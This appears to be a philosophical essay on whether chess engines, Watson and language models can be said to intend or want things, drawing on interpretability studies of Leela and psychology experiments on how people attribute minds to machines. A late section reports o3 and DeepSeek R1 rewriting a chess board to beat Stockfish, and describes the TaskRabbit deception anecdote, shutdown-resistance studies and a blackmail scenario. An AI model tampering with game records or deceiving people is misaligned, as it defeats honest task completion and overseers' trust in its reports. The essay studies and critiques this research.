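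For the televised match against Jennings and Rutter, the team changed the objective again. In practice games, Watson had counted only first place as a success. After much debate about what it would be worth to beat just one of the two champions, the team gave second place half credit:

value = P(first) + 0.5 × P(second)

Suppose that Watson had to choose between these two bets, for which the figures are invented:

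```
               first    second    third     value
Large bet ....  60%       10%      30%       0.65
Small bet ....  56%       38%       6%       0.75
```

*Watson's wagering strategies* (Tesauro, 2011) says that the prizes of $300,000 for second place and $200,000 for third led to "a different objective than simply trying to win the match". With this objective, Watson preferred a larger bet only if it raised the chance of coming first by more than it raised the chance of coming third. Otherwise it would make the smaller bet, even if the larger one gave it a better chance of winning.

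This doesn't rule out that Watson intended to win, since a human contestant who plays safe to avoid coming last may still intend to win. But a more exact description of Watson's aim would add that finishing second had some value.

Watson chose clues in a different way. As long as any Daily Doubles remained hidden, it picked the square with the highest value of this sum:

chance that the square hides a Daily Double + 0.1 × chance of keeping control of the board

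This rule does not include the chance of winning. The team had found in simulations that hunting for Daily Doubles was a good way to win. Watson won about 62% of matches against models of the show's ten best players when it chose squares from left to right and top to bottom, and about 71% when it used this rule.

We can say that Watson picked a square in order to find a Daily Double, since a different estimate of where the Daily Doubles were would have led it to pick a different square. It is less clear that it wanted to find one in order to win. The team had worked out beforehand how finding Daily Doubles would help Watson win, and Watson followed a rule to hunt for them whatever the scores were. When it bet, Watson itself worked out how each bet would affect its chances of winning. So "it did that in order to win" can be true of Watson for one decision and true only of its designers for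 the next.

### The $947 bet on "Toronto"

The "U.S. Cities" clue that Watson got wrong was the Final Jeopardy clue of the first televised game. Contestants had to name a city whose largest airport is named after a World War II hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson wrote "What is Toronto?????" It lost only $947. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*, Watson had $36,681 before the bet, while Rutter had $5,400 and Jennings had $2,400.

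Contestants place their bets when they have seen only the category, so Watson would have bet the same $947 even if the clue had been easy for it to answer. The *New Scientist* report quoted in Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* therefore can't be right that Watson bet so little because it knew it was unsure of the answer.

Watson used a statistical model, based on its record in thousands of past Final Jeopardy categories, to predict from the title "U.S. Cities" alone how likely it was to be right. Tesauro and colleagues mention this category, along with Shakespeare and US Presidents, as one where Watson's confidence was unusually low. Ferrucci said the bet was also small because Watson was ahead and had a whole game still to play.

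To calculate the bet, Watson sampled the bets its opponents might make and considered all eight combinations of right and wrong answers by the three players. It then estimated what the resulting scores would be worth at the start of the second game, using tables the team had made by simulating second games. The team had made the program fast enough to consider bets other than round numbers. People chose the method and objective that produced the $947 bet, but nobody at IBM chose the amount.

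"Watson bet little to protect its lead" therefore describes something real in the machine, because the scores went into the calculation and different scores could have led to a different bet. Nothing in the machine corresponds to the other explanation, "Watson bet little because it doubted Toronto." Both explanations treat Watson as a rational player, so we can't use how sensible the bet looks to choose between them. Dennett could reply that anyone who gives the second explanation is mistaken about what information Watson had, and could have corrected the mistake by checking the rules of the show.

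The game scores and the bet had no influence on how Watson ranked its possible answers. The answer-finding part gave Toronto a confidence of 14% and Chicago 11%. Ferrucci said that Chicago would have come first if the clue had begun "This U.S. city". On an ordinary clue, the strategy component would have kept Watson from buzzing with such low confidence, but in Final Jeopardy every player has to answer.

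So the strategy component had something like the aim of winning but did not process the meaning of the clues. The team's simulated games contained no clues, only the chances that each player would buzz and be right. The other part worked on what the clues meant, and nothing in it represented winning. When we say that Watson intended to win, we describe the whole machine by what one part of it did. We describe people this way too, as when we say that Jennings intended to win without thinking that every part of his brain was trying to.

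### Did Watson mind looking stupid?

By default, Watson tried to buzz when its confidence in its best answer was above about 50%. At exactly 50%, buzzing would not change its score on average, but not buzzing would give its opponents a better chance to add to their scores.

Near the end of a game, Watson set this threshold by estimating how buzzing would affect its chance of winning. In one practice game it had $28,000 with one $800 clue left before Final Jeopardy, and its opponents had $13,500 and $12,800. A right answer would have put Watson out of reach, and a wrong one would have left it no worse off than staying silent, because either way the second-place player would have had to answer correctly to stay in contention. The threshold therefore fell to zero, meaning that Watson should buzz however poor its answer was, even though a contestant who didn't want to look stupid might hesitate.

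In later tests, Watson's calculations rated a deliberately wrong answer above a right one. If the second player has exactly half the leader's score before Final Jeopardy, the leader can guarantee at least a tie for first by betting nothing. The second player can then tie by betting everything and answering correctly. Suppose the leader has $18,800, Watson has $10,000, and the last ordinary clue is worth $1,200. The leader answers it wrongly and drops to $17,600. If Watson then buzzes and also gets it wrong, it drops to $8,800, exactly half the leader's score. The strategy component could rate the wrong answer higher because its objective was to finish first, with no separate reward for being right.

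The team did care about appearances. For certain Final Jeopardy positions, the strategy component recommended a small, tricky bet. In the first series of practice games, the team overrode it and had Watson make the standard bet. They weren't sure that their model of human betting was accurate enough, and they also thought that Watson would look bad if it bet small and was wrong, and might suffer an embarrassing loss if it bet small and was right. The changed rule that Watson then followed didn't include anything about embarrassment. This gives some support to reading "it doesn't want to look stupid" as a remark about the team, though the remark, which Markoff quotes, was about buzzing, not betting.

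By the end of the second televised game, Watson could no longer lose, and its buzzing calculation favored neither buzzing nor staying silent on the last five clues. Ward and colleagues define intention by what an agent would do if the outcome were certain anyway. By that definition, Watson's indifference is a sign that the calculation had been directed at the result of the match and not at answering questions.

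### Looking ahead without a search

Leela's neural network has a policy head, which gives each legal move a probability, and a value head, which predicts the result of the game. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off Leela's search and studied how the network proposes a move from a single evaluation of the position. Without search, the network can reach a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Since there is no search tree, any look-ahead must be something the network learned to do within its 15 layers.

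The network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, and each layer updates these lists, so the researchers could examine what the network was storing about a particular square halfway through its calculation. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

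First, they looked for the squares that mattered most. They made a small change to the board that altered the best move, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on this altered board. Then they ran it on the original board, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. Researchers call this activation patching. They measured its effect on the log odds of the right move, which for a move with probability p is:

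log odds = ln( p ÷ (1 − p) )

In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the changed one and the one where the first move would land, averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

The researchers also found a connection that carries this information to where it is used. Leela's network has 360 "attention heads", which pass information between squares. One of them often passed information from the square of the third move to the square of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example). When the researchers blocked only this connection, the log odds of the right move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Blocking the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

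Finally, they trained a simple program, called a probe, to read the third move from the network's internal numbers, and it was right 92% of the time. A probe trained on a network with random settings was right only 15% of the time, so the first probe was not just computing the move on its own.

The annotators' test was to close the king's file and see whether the engine would still give up its knight. In these experiments, the researchers instead left the board alone and altered what the network had computed about h4. If the knight move then becomes much less likely, we have good reason to say that the network plays it because of the rook move. The researchers selected puzzles that were hard, had one best line and were within Leela's ability. They did not claim that the network looks ahead in every position, nor did they test whether it compares different lines.

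Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the work to longer puzzles and found traces of moves up to the seventh, the player's own fourth. The traces grew fainter with distance. A probe for the seventh move was rarely right, but it was more accurate than a probe on a random network. The extent of look-ahead depended heavily on the type of position, and the head that Jenner and colleagues identified mattered more when the line ended in checkmate.

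Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two good lines, where the network gave each line a probability of about a half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to begin the other. We would expect this if the network weighs one continuation against another, which is closer to choosing than following a single line would be.

### Checkmates that the network finds but does not play

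A line leading to checkmate inside the network doesn't prove that the network intends to give checkmate. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of positions in which this conclusion would be wrong.

The researchers fed the numbers from each layer of the network into its final, move-choosing step to see which move it would have picked if it had stopped there. In many puzzles, a middle layer gave the right move but the final output was a different one. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". They included only puzzles in which the network would probably play the rest of the winning line if someone else made the first move for it, so it was not simply unable to finish the attack.

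Of these puzzles, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and 45.6% had a winning line that ended in checkmate. In 68.3%, the network replaced the right move with a quiet one. The look-ahead experiments gave similar results on these puzzles and the solved ones, though the effects were somewhat weaker on the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the third move in up to 79% of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of the solved ones.

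The researchers suspected that the last layers favoured safe play too strongly. To test this, they adjusted the numbers in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 ordinary puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had missed before, but it failed 129 that it had solved, so caution is sometimes correct even in puzzles.

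What the network computes in its middle layers is poor evidence of an intention unless it also controls the move. In one forgotten puzzle, the network has a checkmate in two moves but gives the first of them a probability of only 5.8% and plays something else. Someone who looked only at the middle layers might report that it intends to mate. A human player might similarly see a sacrifice, follow it through to checkmate, and then worry about her own king and play safe. We would say that she saw the mate, and perhaps that she was tempted by it, but not that she intended it.

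In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's value head predicted a better result after the right move than after the move the network chose. The researchers got this figure by giving the value head the positions after each of the two moves and comparing its predictions. The network never made this comparison when it was choosing, because the value head predicts the result only from the position it receives. The figure therefore doesn't show that the network knew the mate was better and chose another move anyway.

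Leela's search does make such comparisons, and with enough searching the full engine finds the forgotten moves. "It intends to mate" can therefore be true of Leela as people normally use it and false of its policy network in the same position. All three studies were mainly about the network alone, but annotators who say what Leela is trying to do nearly always mean the engine with its search.

The policy network is also an unlikely place to find the aim of winning. Like AlphaZero's network, it learned to match the moves a search had favoured, and it has no number for a win that a programmer could reverse to make it play to lose. The value head predicts the result but doesn't propose moves. The search uses the policy network to choose which moves to examine and the value head's predictions to judge them. Without the search, the closest thing to changing the network's aim may be the adjustment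 that made it less cautious, which changed its style more than its goal.

### Is a represented move an intended one?

One could object that none of these experiments is about intention, because representing a future move is not the same as intending it. A spectator who notices that the rook can give checkmate on h4 represents that move, and so does the opponent who fears it, but neither intends it. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot settle whether the network is planning or only matching patterns in a sophisticated way.

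A defender of the network can reply that the spectator's thought does not cause the knight move. In the puzzles Leela solves, the information about the rook move does help cause it, and a large part of what an intention does is lead us to take steps towards a goal. It may not matter much if the mechanism is a kind of pattern matching, since strong human players recognise patterns too. A grandmaster who recognises a familiar sacrifice at a glance still plays it in order to give checkmate.

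This reply is good but incomplete, because a later move can affect the present one without being intended. The opponent's threats also affect what the network plays, and it doesn't intend those. In the forgotten puzzles, information about the mating line still raised the probability of the right move, though not by enough for the network to play it. To count as intended, a later move would at least have to be the network's own, and the network would have to choose its present move because of it.

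The knight move in the solved puzzle meets both requirements, so it seems fair to say that the network plays the knight to g6 in order to mate on h4. It is harder to show that, when it moves the knight, it intends to move the rook next. Once Black has taken the knight, the network chooses its next move from scratch, and the version that both Cruz and Jenner's team studied does not receive the earlier positions as input. It will play the rook to h4 because that is now checkmate, not because it had chosen the move earlier.

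## What people mean when they say that a computer wants or intends something

Even if we knew exactly how a chess engine picks its moves, we might not know what a player means when she says that it wants to win. For that we need evidence about speakers, and asking them may not tell us much. *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, describes a man who accepts that ChatGPT is only a sophisticated program but still finds it hard to avoid words like "know" and "think". People like him can deny that they mean these words literally, but this doesn't explain what they do mean.

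Psychologists, philosophers and linguists have collected several kinds of evidence. Nearly all of it is about robots and chatbots, so applying it to chess engines takes some care.

### Polite to a computer

Students usually rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks for the rating than when someone else does. In the early 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford tested whether people do the same with computers. A computer presented each student with 20 facts about American culture, tested her on them, and praised its own teaching. She then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. The index of positive ratings was 5.6 for students who answered on the same machine and 4.5 for those who answered on the other. The students showed this difference even though they used computers every day and this one never called itself "I".

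People in these experiments insisted that they were not being polite to the computer. In *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000), Nass and Moon reviewed such findings under the slogan "computers are social actors". They argued that people apply social habits to machines without thinking, and not because they believe the machines are like humans. If so, someone can treat a computer as though it had feelings while sincerely denying that it has any. "It doesn't want to look stupid" could come from a similar habit. Watson answered questions on television as people do, so the speaker may have used words for people without having any opinion about Watson's mind.

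However, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) did not replicate the politeness result. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people at a Dutch university, and the index was 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar's explanation is that computers that responded socially were new in the early 1990s and no longer are. Participants may also have assumed that the two machines were connected, and been polite on both. The first result could also have been partly luck, since it compared two groups of only ten people. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts the failed replication for desktop computers but predicts that people will still treat chatbots socially, because chatbots are new and give stronger social cues.

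Even a solid politeness effect would be weak evidence that people attribute intentions to computers, because people can be polite to a thing out of habit without thinking it is trying to do anything.

### Describing a robot

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) asked more directly about mental states. They made 34 short picture stories about iCub, a robot with a face and eyes, and gave each story a mental explanation, which mentioned something like curiosity or a desire, and a mechanical one, which mentioned something like calibration. 106 Italian speakers used a slider from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental) to show which explanation they found more plausible.

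The average was 40.73, slightly on the mechanical side. The researchers reported that this was reliably above 0, but since nobody could score below 0, it shows only that people sometimes moved the slider away from the mechanical end. The averages differed widely between stories, with one at 10 and another at 78, even though the same robot was in both. Of the 89 people who had no experience with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above it.

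These people also tended to answer near the ends of the scale. Someone who answers 0 for six stories and 100 for four averages 40 without giving a middling answer. So people seem to have used one of two ways of explaining iCub's behavior, depending on the story and the person, and the average doesn't mean they thought it had somewhat less than half a mind.

The slider measured which explanation people preferred, not how they understood it. A person who thinks "iCub was curious" is a figure of speech might still find it a better description of the pictures than one about motors. Marchesi and colleagues acknowledge that people may only treat robots as if they had mental states. They also could not find a good comparison with human beings. When they tried the questionnaire with pictures of a person, participants found the task very strange and the person robotic, because people rarely explain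 a human glance by calibration. In an earlier experiment they describe, people explained a robot's behaviour and a person's in similarly mental terms, but were less confident about the robot.

Whether people attribute intentions to a machine also depends on what it is doing. In 2012 Thierry Chaminade and colleagues scanned people's brains while they played rock-paper-scissors. The players believed that their opponent was a person, a robot with a strategy, or a machine that chose at random. The scans suggested that they thought about the human opponent's intentions, but showed no significant sign that they thought about the robot's. Other researchers replied that rock-paper-scissors needs so little strategy that the players had little reason to think about the robot's intentions. Chess players have much more reason to, so the iCub stories and this game may both be poor guides to how they think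 about a chess engine.

### Irony or a misunderstanding

Suppose you tell someone that you ate fried chicken all day, and she replies, "You ate so healthily!" You hear irony if you think she meant to say something false; otherwise, you will probably think she misunderstood you. Rao, Wu and Cai used such exchanges in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance* to test whether people attribute to an AI the intention that irony requires.

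Their 59 participants, all native speakers of Mandarin, read the same scripted dialogues. Thirty of them believed that a human had written the replies, and 29 believed that they came from an AI companion. Afterwards they classified the replies that did not fit what the first speaker had said:

```
                         told "human"    told "AI"
Irony ...................... 842            634
Misunderstanding ........... 177            455
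Politeness ................. 102             40
```

Irony was the most common answer in both groups, but people who thought they were reading an AI's replies were much more likely to see a mistake. People who judged a reply ironic were about as likely to call it sarcastic or humorous when they thought an AI had written it as when they thought a human had.

The researchers also recorded electrical activity from the scalp as participants read the key word, such as "healthily". About half a second after an ironic word, the voltage is usually higher than after the same word used literally. Psychologists call this the P600 effect, and some think it reflects the effort of reinterpreting what someone said. The effect averaged 0.62 microvolts for replies attributed to a human and 0.35 for those attributed to an AI. An earlier response, around a fifth of a second after the word, was also weaker for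 replies attributed to an AI. Rao and colleagues conclude that people adopt a "partial" intentional stance towards AI.

The classifications are better evidence than the P600 effect, however, because the effect is hard to interpret. It was smaller for AI than for humans, which the researchers take to mean that people attributed less intention to AI. It was also smaller in participants who rated AI as more sincere and trustworthy, which the researchers take to mean that these people found the irony easier to understand. Both interpretations may be right, but then the size of the effect doesn't by itself measure how much intention someone attributes.

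Rao and colleagues treat "misunderstanding" as closer to a mechanical explanation, but "misunderstand" is also a mental word. The participants who chose it doubted that the AI had meant to be ironic, but they may still have thought it was trying to reply sensibly. A chess player makes a similar distinction when she says that the program didn't mean to sacrifice the bishop and just missed the capture.

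### Lies and metaphors

On the usual definition, a lie requires an intention to deceive. Kneer (2021, *Can a Robot Lie?*) found in an experiment with 399 participants that ordinary people ascribe this intention to artificial agents, call a robot's false statement a lie as readily as a person's, and blame the robot as much.

Someone who agrees on a questionnaire that a robot intended to deceive may mean it only figuratively but have no way to say so. Michael Stuart and Kneer addressed this problem in another 2021 paper, *Guilty Artificial Minds*. Their participants read about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm, and ascribed similar mental states to it whether it was a person, a group or a robot. When the researchers then gave them the option of saying that the robot "knew" only in a metaphorical sense, they generally did not choose it.

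This is some of the most direct evidence against the view that such talk is always metaphorical, though the experiment was about knowledge and desire rather than intention, and it used a written story. Readers who accept that a character in a story is a robot may also accept that it has a mind, as they would in science fiction, without thinking the same of the program on their laptop. We would expect this if, as Clark and Fischer argue, robots depict agents. A better test for chess would be to question people who have just lost to an engine.

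### Verbs in the news

Researchers can also study what people write outside psychology experiments. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University, with two colleagues, searched more than 20 billion words of news articles from 20 countries for "AI" and "ChatGPT" paired with mental verbs such as "learns", "means", "understands" and "needs". They told Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, that they had expected to find humanising language everywhere, but the pairings were less frequent than earlier writing on the subject had suggested.

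Many of the pairings they did find were not clearly humanising. "AI means" may introduce a consequence, as in "AI means fewer jobs", and "AI needs" may no more imply a mind than "the car needs petrol" does. Mackiewicz told Draisey that a computer can easily count such pairs but working out their meaning in context is harder.

Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, seem at first to contradict this. They found some anthropomorphic description of AI in 88% of the news articles they examined, and in 74% of a year's abstracts from a leading conference on language technology. But they counted whole articles and abstracts, and a single phrase is enough to include one. Suppose that one sentence in 20 humanises AI, and that an article has 40 sentences. If the sentences are independent, the chance of finding at least one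 is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87

Humanising sentences can be rare even if most articles contain at least one. The two teams also looked for different things, since a writer can humanise a program without using any of the verbs on a list.

Journalists have editors and style guides, so their articles may not show how people talk when they are less careful. *Tracing the Humanisation of AI* (de Haan, 2025), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, found that people on Twitter humanised ChatGPT markedly more than the news media did. Chess commentary probably differs even more from ordinary news, because an annotator has to explain what each move is for, and it is hard to do this for forty moves without words like "tries" and "wants".

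### Deep Blue's rook move

In the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue was losing to Kasparov when, on its 44th move, it made a rook move that did nothing to stop his advancing pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn and the machine's operators resigned. Kasparov's side wondered why the machine had not played a more natural move, a check with the same rook. That night, the story goes, they worked out that the check would also have lost, but only after 20 moves or so. They concluded that Deep Blue had looked that far ahead, seen that the check was hopeless, and rejected it.

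The best-known account of what happened is in Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, told Silver that a bug caused the move. The program had failed to select a move and, as a last resort, picked one at random.

This part of the story is fairly reliable, because Campbell was in a position to know and his admission makes the machine look worse, though Silver published it 15 years after the match. It is less certain what Kasparov believed. Silver also suggested that the rook move shook Kasparov's confidence and contributed to his loss in the second game, in which he resigned a position that analysts soon afterwards thought he could have drawn. That is a guess about Kasparov's state of mind, and he had other reasons to be impressed by Deep Blue's play in that game.

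If Campbell is right, anyone who said that Deep Blue moved the rook in order to avoid a slower defeat was wrong. Such a mistake is possible if these sentences are literal, since literal sentences can be false. But Toon can also explain it, because a random choice gives us no grounds for pretending that the program had this reason. Dennett can say that a breakdown undermines explanations from the intentional stance as well as predictions. The story therefore does not help us choose between these views. It does count against the view that we can read whatever purpose we like into a machine's moves, because one discovery about the program showed that this purpose was not there.

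Kasparov's side also had a practical reason to get the explanation right. If Deep Blue could search 20 moves ahead in such positions, Kasparov would have to play differently in the next game. To plan for that game, he only needed to know how far the program had searched, and everyone in the dispute accepts that programs search. He could therefore take the explanation seriously without deciding whether a machine really intends anything.

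People also make the opposite mistake. In the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol in 2016, AlphaGo's 37th move was so unusual that commentators wondered whether it was an error. The program had chosen the move because it rated it highly, and the move turned out to be very strong. The commentators had only the moves to judge by, as did the people who found a purpose behind a random move in 1997.

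### First reactions and second thoughts

People's immediate responses can differ from what they say on reflection. Nass's participants favoured the computer in their ratings and then denied having been polite to it. But immediate and later responses agreed in the irony experiment, where brain responses within a second and classifications made after the session both suggested that people attribute less intention to an AI than to a human.

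Quick remarks and considered judgments both have weaknesses as evidence. Quick remarks are less likely to reflect a theory about machines, and they show which words come naturally. But people also say that a stuck drawer doesn't want to open. When they have time to think, they can use what they know about how the thing works and take back a remark like that. They may also take back a true remark because they are embarrassed or because someone once told them that machines only follow instructions.

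Neither kind of evidence can settle whether a program intends to win, because that depends on the program as well as on what the words mean. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 club players, given a day to think, say that their engine really does intend to win. We would have good reason to think they mean it literally. But if they say so because they believe the engine settles on a plan early and sticks to it, they would be mistaken, since many engines don't do this. Kasparov's side apparently made a similar mistake about the rook move.

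We could then explain to them how the engine chooses each move and ask again. If most of them changed their minds, this would suggest that commitment to a plan is part of what they mean by "intends". If they still said yes, a philosopher who thinks intending requires such commitment would have to argue that 900 chess players misuse the word, or admit to using it more narrowly than they do. We could do the same with players who say no. Some of them may think an engine only carries out moves its programmers chose, and might answer differently once they learned that nobody had chosen the moves.

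## Language models and the claim that they intend to cheat or deceive

People can ask a language model why it did something and get an answer in sentences, which they can't do with a chess engine such as Stockfish. A language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their replies by predicting one token after another. Before replying, reasoning models also write out some working, called a chain of thought, which may include sentences such as "I need to win this game".

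A language model has no equivalent of the line of code that scores checkmate in a chess program. A user can ask it to play to lose, then ask it to write a poem in the voice of a character. So if a language model intended to win, the aim may have come from its training, its instructions or a character it was playing.

### Rewriting the board

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish, and some of the models changed the recorded position in their own favour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. Models tampered especially when the researchers told them they could not win by normal play.

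The claim that o3 intended to win goes beyond these figures, because a model that loses track of a game may also produce an impossible position, and nobody would call that an attempt to win. If o3 rewrote the board in order to win, the changes should favour its own side, and it should make fewer of them against an opponent it could beat honestly. On the counterfactual definition, it should also leave the board alone if it is certain to win anyway.

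Saying that o3 intended to cheat claims more than saying that it tampered with the game. A child who has never learned the rules may move the pieces around to save a lost game, but she isn't cheating, because she doesn't know this is forbidden. How often o3 tampered doesn't show whether it treated the rules of chess as part of its task. On Haugeland's view of cheats, o3 can at most have intended the record to show a win.

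Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often hacked the game, but they object that the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks, on the grounds that a model might be making them "intentionally" to confuse the engine. Such a move might also be a blunder, which can look the same on the board as a trick, so the researchers needed separate evidence of intention before counting it as a hack.

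### Washoe, Nim and research on scheming

Summerfield and his co-authors work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Their complaint about chess is part of a wider criticism of research on "scheming", or covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not want a system to have. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

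The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. She may have invented a name for it, or she may have signed for the water and then for the bird. Researchers at the time recorded the feats that impressed them without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's best-known "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange.

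Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming. In a popular anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit and posed as a blind person. People who repeat it often leave out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In other studies, researchers tell a model to finish a set of maths problems and then tell it to shut down. If it sometimes carries on with the problems, they may report that it resists being shut down. Summerfield and colleagues compare this to a model that is told to recommend one dessert and then given information that another is better, where nobody would be alarmed if it wavered between the two.

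They also hold that a deceiver must mislead someone with false information while privately keeping an accurate picture of the facts. A model that writes something false may just have made an error.

But Terrace's explanation suggested that Nim signed to get the orange, which is still an aim, though a simpler one than conversation. Similarly, a model that was only following instructions could still have had an intention, because a person who follows an instruction to win usually intends to win. Summerfield and colleagues think a model that does harm only on instruction is much less worrying than one that forms harmful goals unprompted. That is a good reason to find out where an aim came from, but it does not show that an instructed model has no aim.

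### Playing a part

In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues proposed treating a model's dialogue as role play. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, explain that this lets us describe humanlike talk without crediting the model with human properties it lacks. When a model writes "I want to win", we can read this as a character's line rather than the model's own wish. The pretence here is in what the model writes, whereas in Toon's fictionalism it is in how people describe a mind.

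Summerfield and colleagues compare a model to an actor who can improvise a gangster or an autocrat. We can't infer from the performance what the actor wants or how he will behave at home. The comparison gives us good reason not to generalise from a single scenario, since a model that blackmails someone in a story about office intrigue may not do so when sorting invoices.

The comparison with an actor is less helpful for understanding what lies behind the role. An actor has his own beliefs and wishes, and he intends to give a performance. Summerfield and colleagues doubt that a model can literally pretend, because pretending requires an identity to keep separate from the part, and they think models have no single identity. By the same reasoning, a model can't literally be an actor, and if nobody is behind the character, the character's aim may be the only one.

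Actions are also a problem for the role-play account because they can have real effects. A chess engine's captures count in the tournament even if the player behind them is imaginary, and a language model playing a cheat may likewise change the real record of a game. We could still say that only the character intended the change, but to predict what happens to the record, we would need to know what the character wants.

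### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models don't make choices in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability, and a further rule picks one, often partly at random. Here are invented figures for the word that follows "To beat this engine, I will":

```
attack ..... 0.70
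defend ..... 0.20
cheat ...... 0.10
```

If the rule draws at random according to these figures, one run in ten will continue with "cheat". Keshet argues that this randomness makes an output unpredictable but does not make the model its author. A person who makes a promise treats it as her own and can later admit that she broke it. Keshet thinks a model has no point of view from which to do this, since its words have meaning only for the people who read them. Similarly, a thermometer can malfunction and show the wrong temperature without being mistaken about anything.

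According to Keshet, a chain of thought does not change this, because the model produces each step of its reasoning in the same way as any other text and does not weigh reasons as reasons. If it generates several answers, it usually selects one by likelihood, by agreement among the answers or by a score that someone else defined.

Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, as Deep Blue's last-resort rook move illustrates. But o3 and DeepSeek R1 both generate text token by token, so that alone can't explain why one tampered far more often than the other. The difference probably comes from the probabilities each model assigns to tokens and the computation that produces them. Someone who thinks o3 chose to tamper would look for the choice there.

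Keshet also writes that models learn by predicting text and that sampling comes in only after training. That leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training for reasoning models. The model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model's behaviour therefore depends partly on what has worked before. Reinforcement learning doesn't give the model commitments, but Keshet's conclusion is about moral responsibility, which requires more than intention. Anscombe's cat intends to catch the bird, but nobody holds it morally responsible.

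### The party in Smallville

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing systems have beliefs and desires. They discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with a program and a set of files that record the agent's observations, goals and plans. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met every resident, invited them all, asked what activities they would like and used their suggestions.

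On one common theory, the agent wanted to hold a party, because to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and the agent did act in such ways. Dennett's theory gives the same answer, because little besides the party connects the agent's conversations. Anyone who also requires the desire to be inside the agent can point to a sentence in its files, which the program feeds into its planning. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that almost all the theories they consider allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. The main exceptions are theories that tie desire to pleasure, or belief to conscious experience.

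Their argument is about belief and desire, but the agent also comes closer than Leela to having intentions in Bratman's sense. Each day it decides on a plan, stores it and acts on it, revising it if something comes up. Leela keeps only old calculations from one move to the next.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute the desire to the whole agent, which includes the files and the program. On their view, the agent could have the desire even if people wrote the goal into its description and the language model was only writing what a keen host would do. A language model without lasting aims could still be part of an agent that has them, just as the part of Watson that found answers had no representation of winning.

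### "It only predicts the next token"

Grzankowski and colleagues argue that "it merely predicts tokens", an objection many people would raise, is compatible with nearly anything a model might do. It would have been just as true of o3 if o3 had played honest chess and lost, so it gives us no reason to expect tampering, whereas "it wants to win" does. They add that predicting a token can itself involve reasoning. To predict what follows "2 + 2 =", for example, a model may have to do the sum.

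Another common reply is that models make mistakes that nobody with the real ability would make. A tutor would stop believing that a student understood arithmetic if she did well on the tutor's own tests but only guessed on everyone else's. Grzankowski and colleagues accept this kind of argument but think people use it too quickly. Models have had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", for example, but they receive the word in chunks rather than as separate letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. Similarly, a model that tampers with a chess game under one set of instructions and plays fairly under another may have no aim of winning, or it may have understood the instructions differently.

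Grzankowski and colleagues defend what they call modest inflationism. They think we can credit models with beliefs and desires if the models meet the conditions of some plausible, undemanding theory and we make clear that we are using the words in that sense. They are much more cautious about consciousness, rational deliberation and moral agency. It is hard to say which group intention belongs to, because having an aim may require little more than a desire that guides action, but the plans Bratman describes normally come from deliberation.

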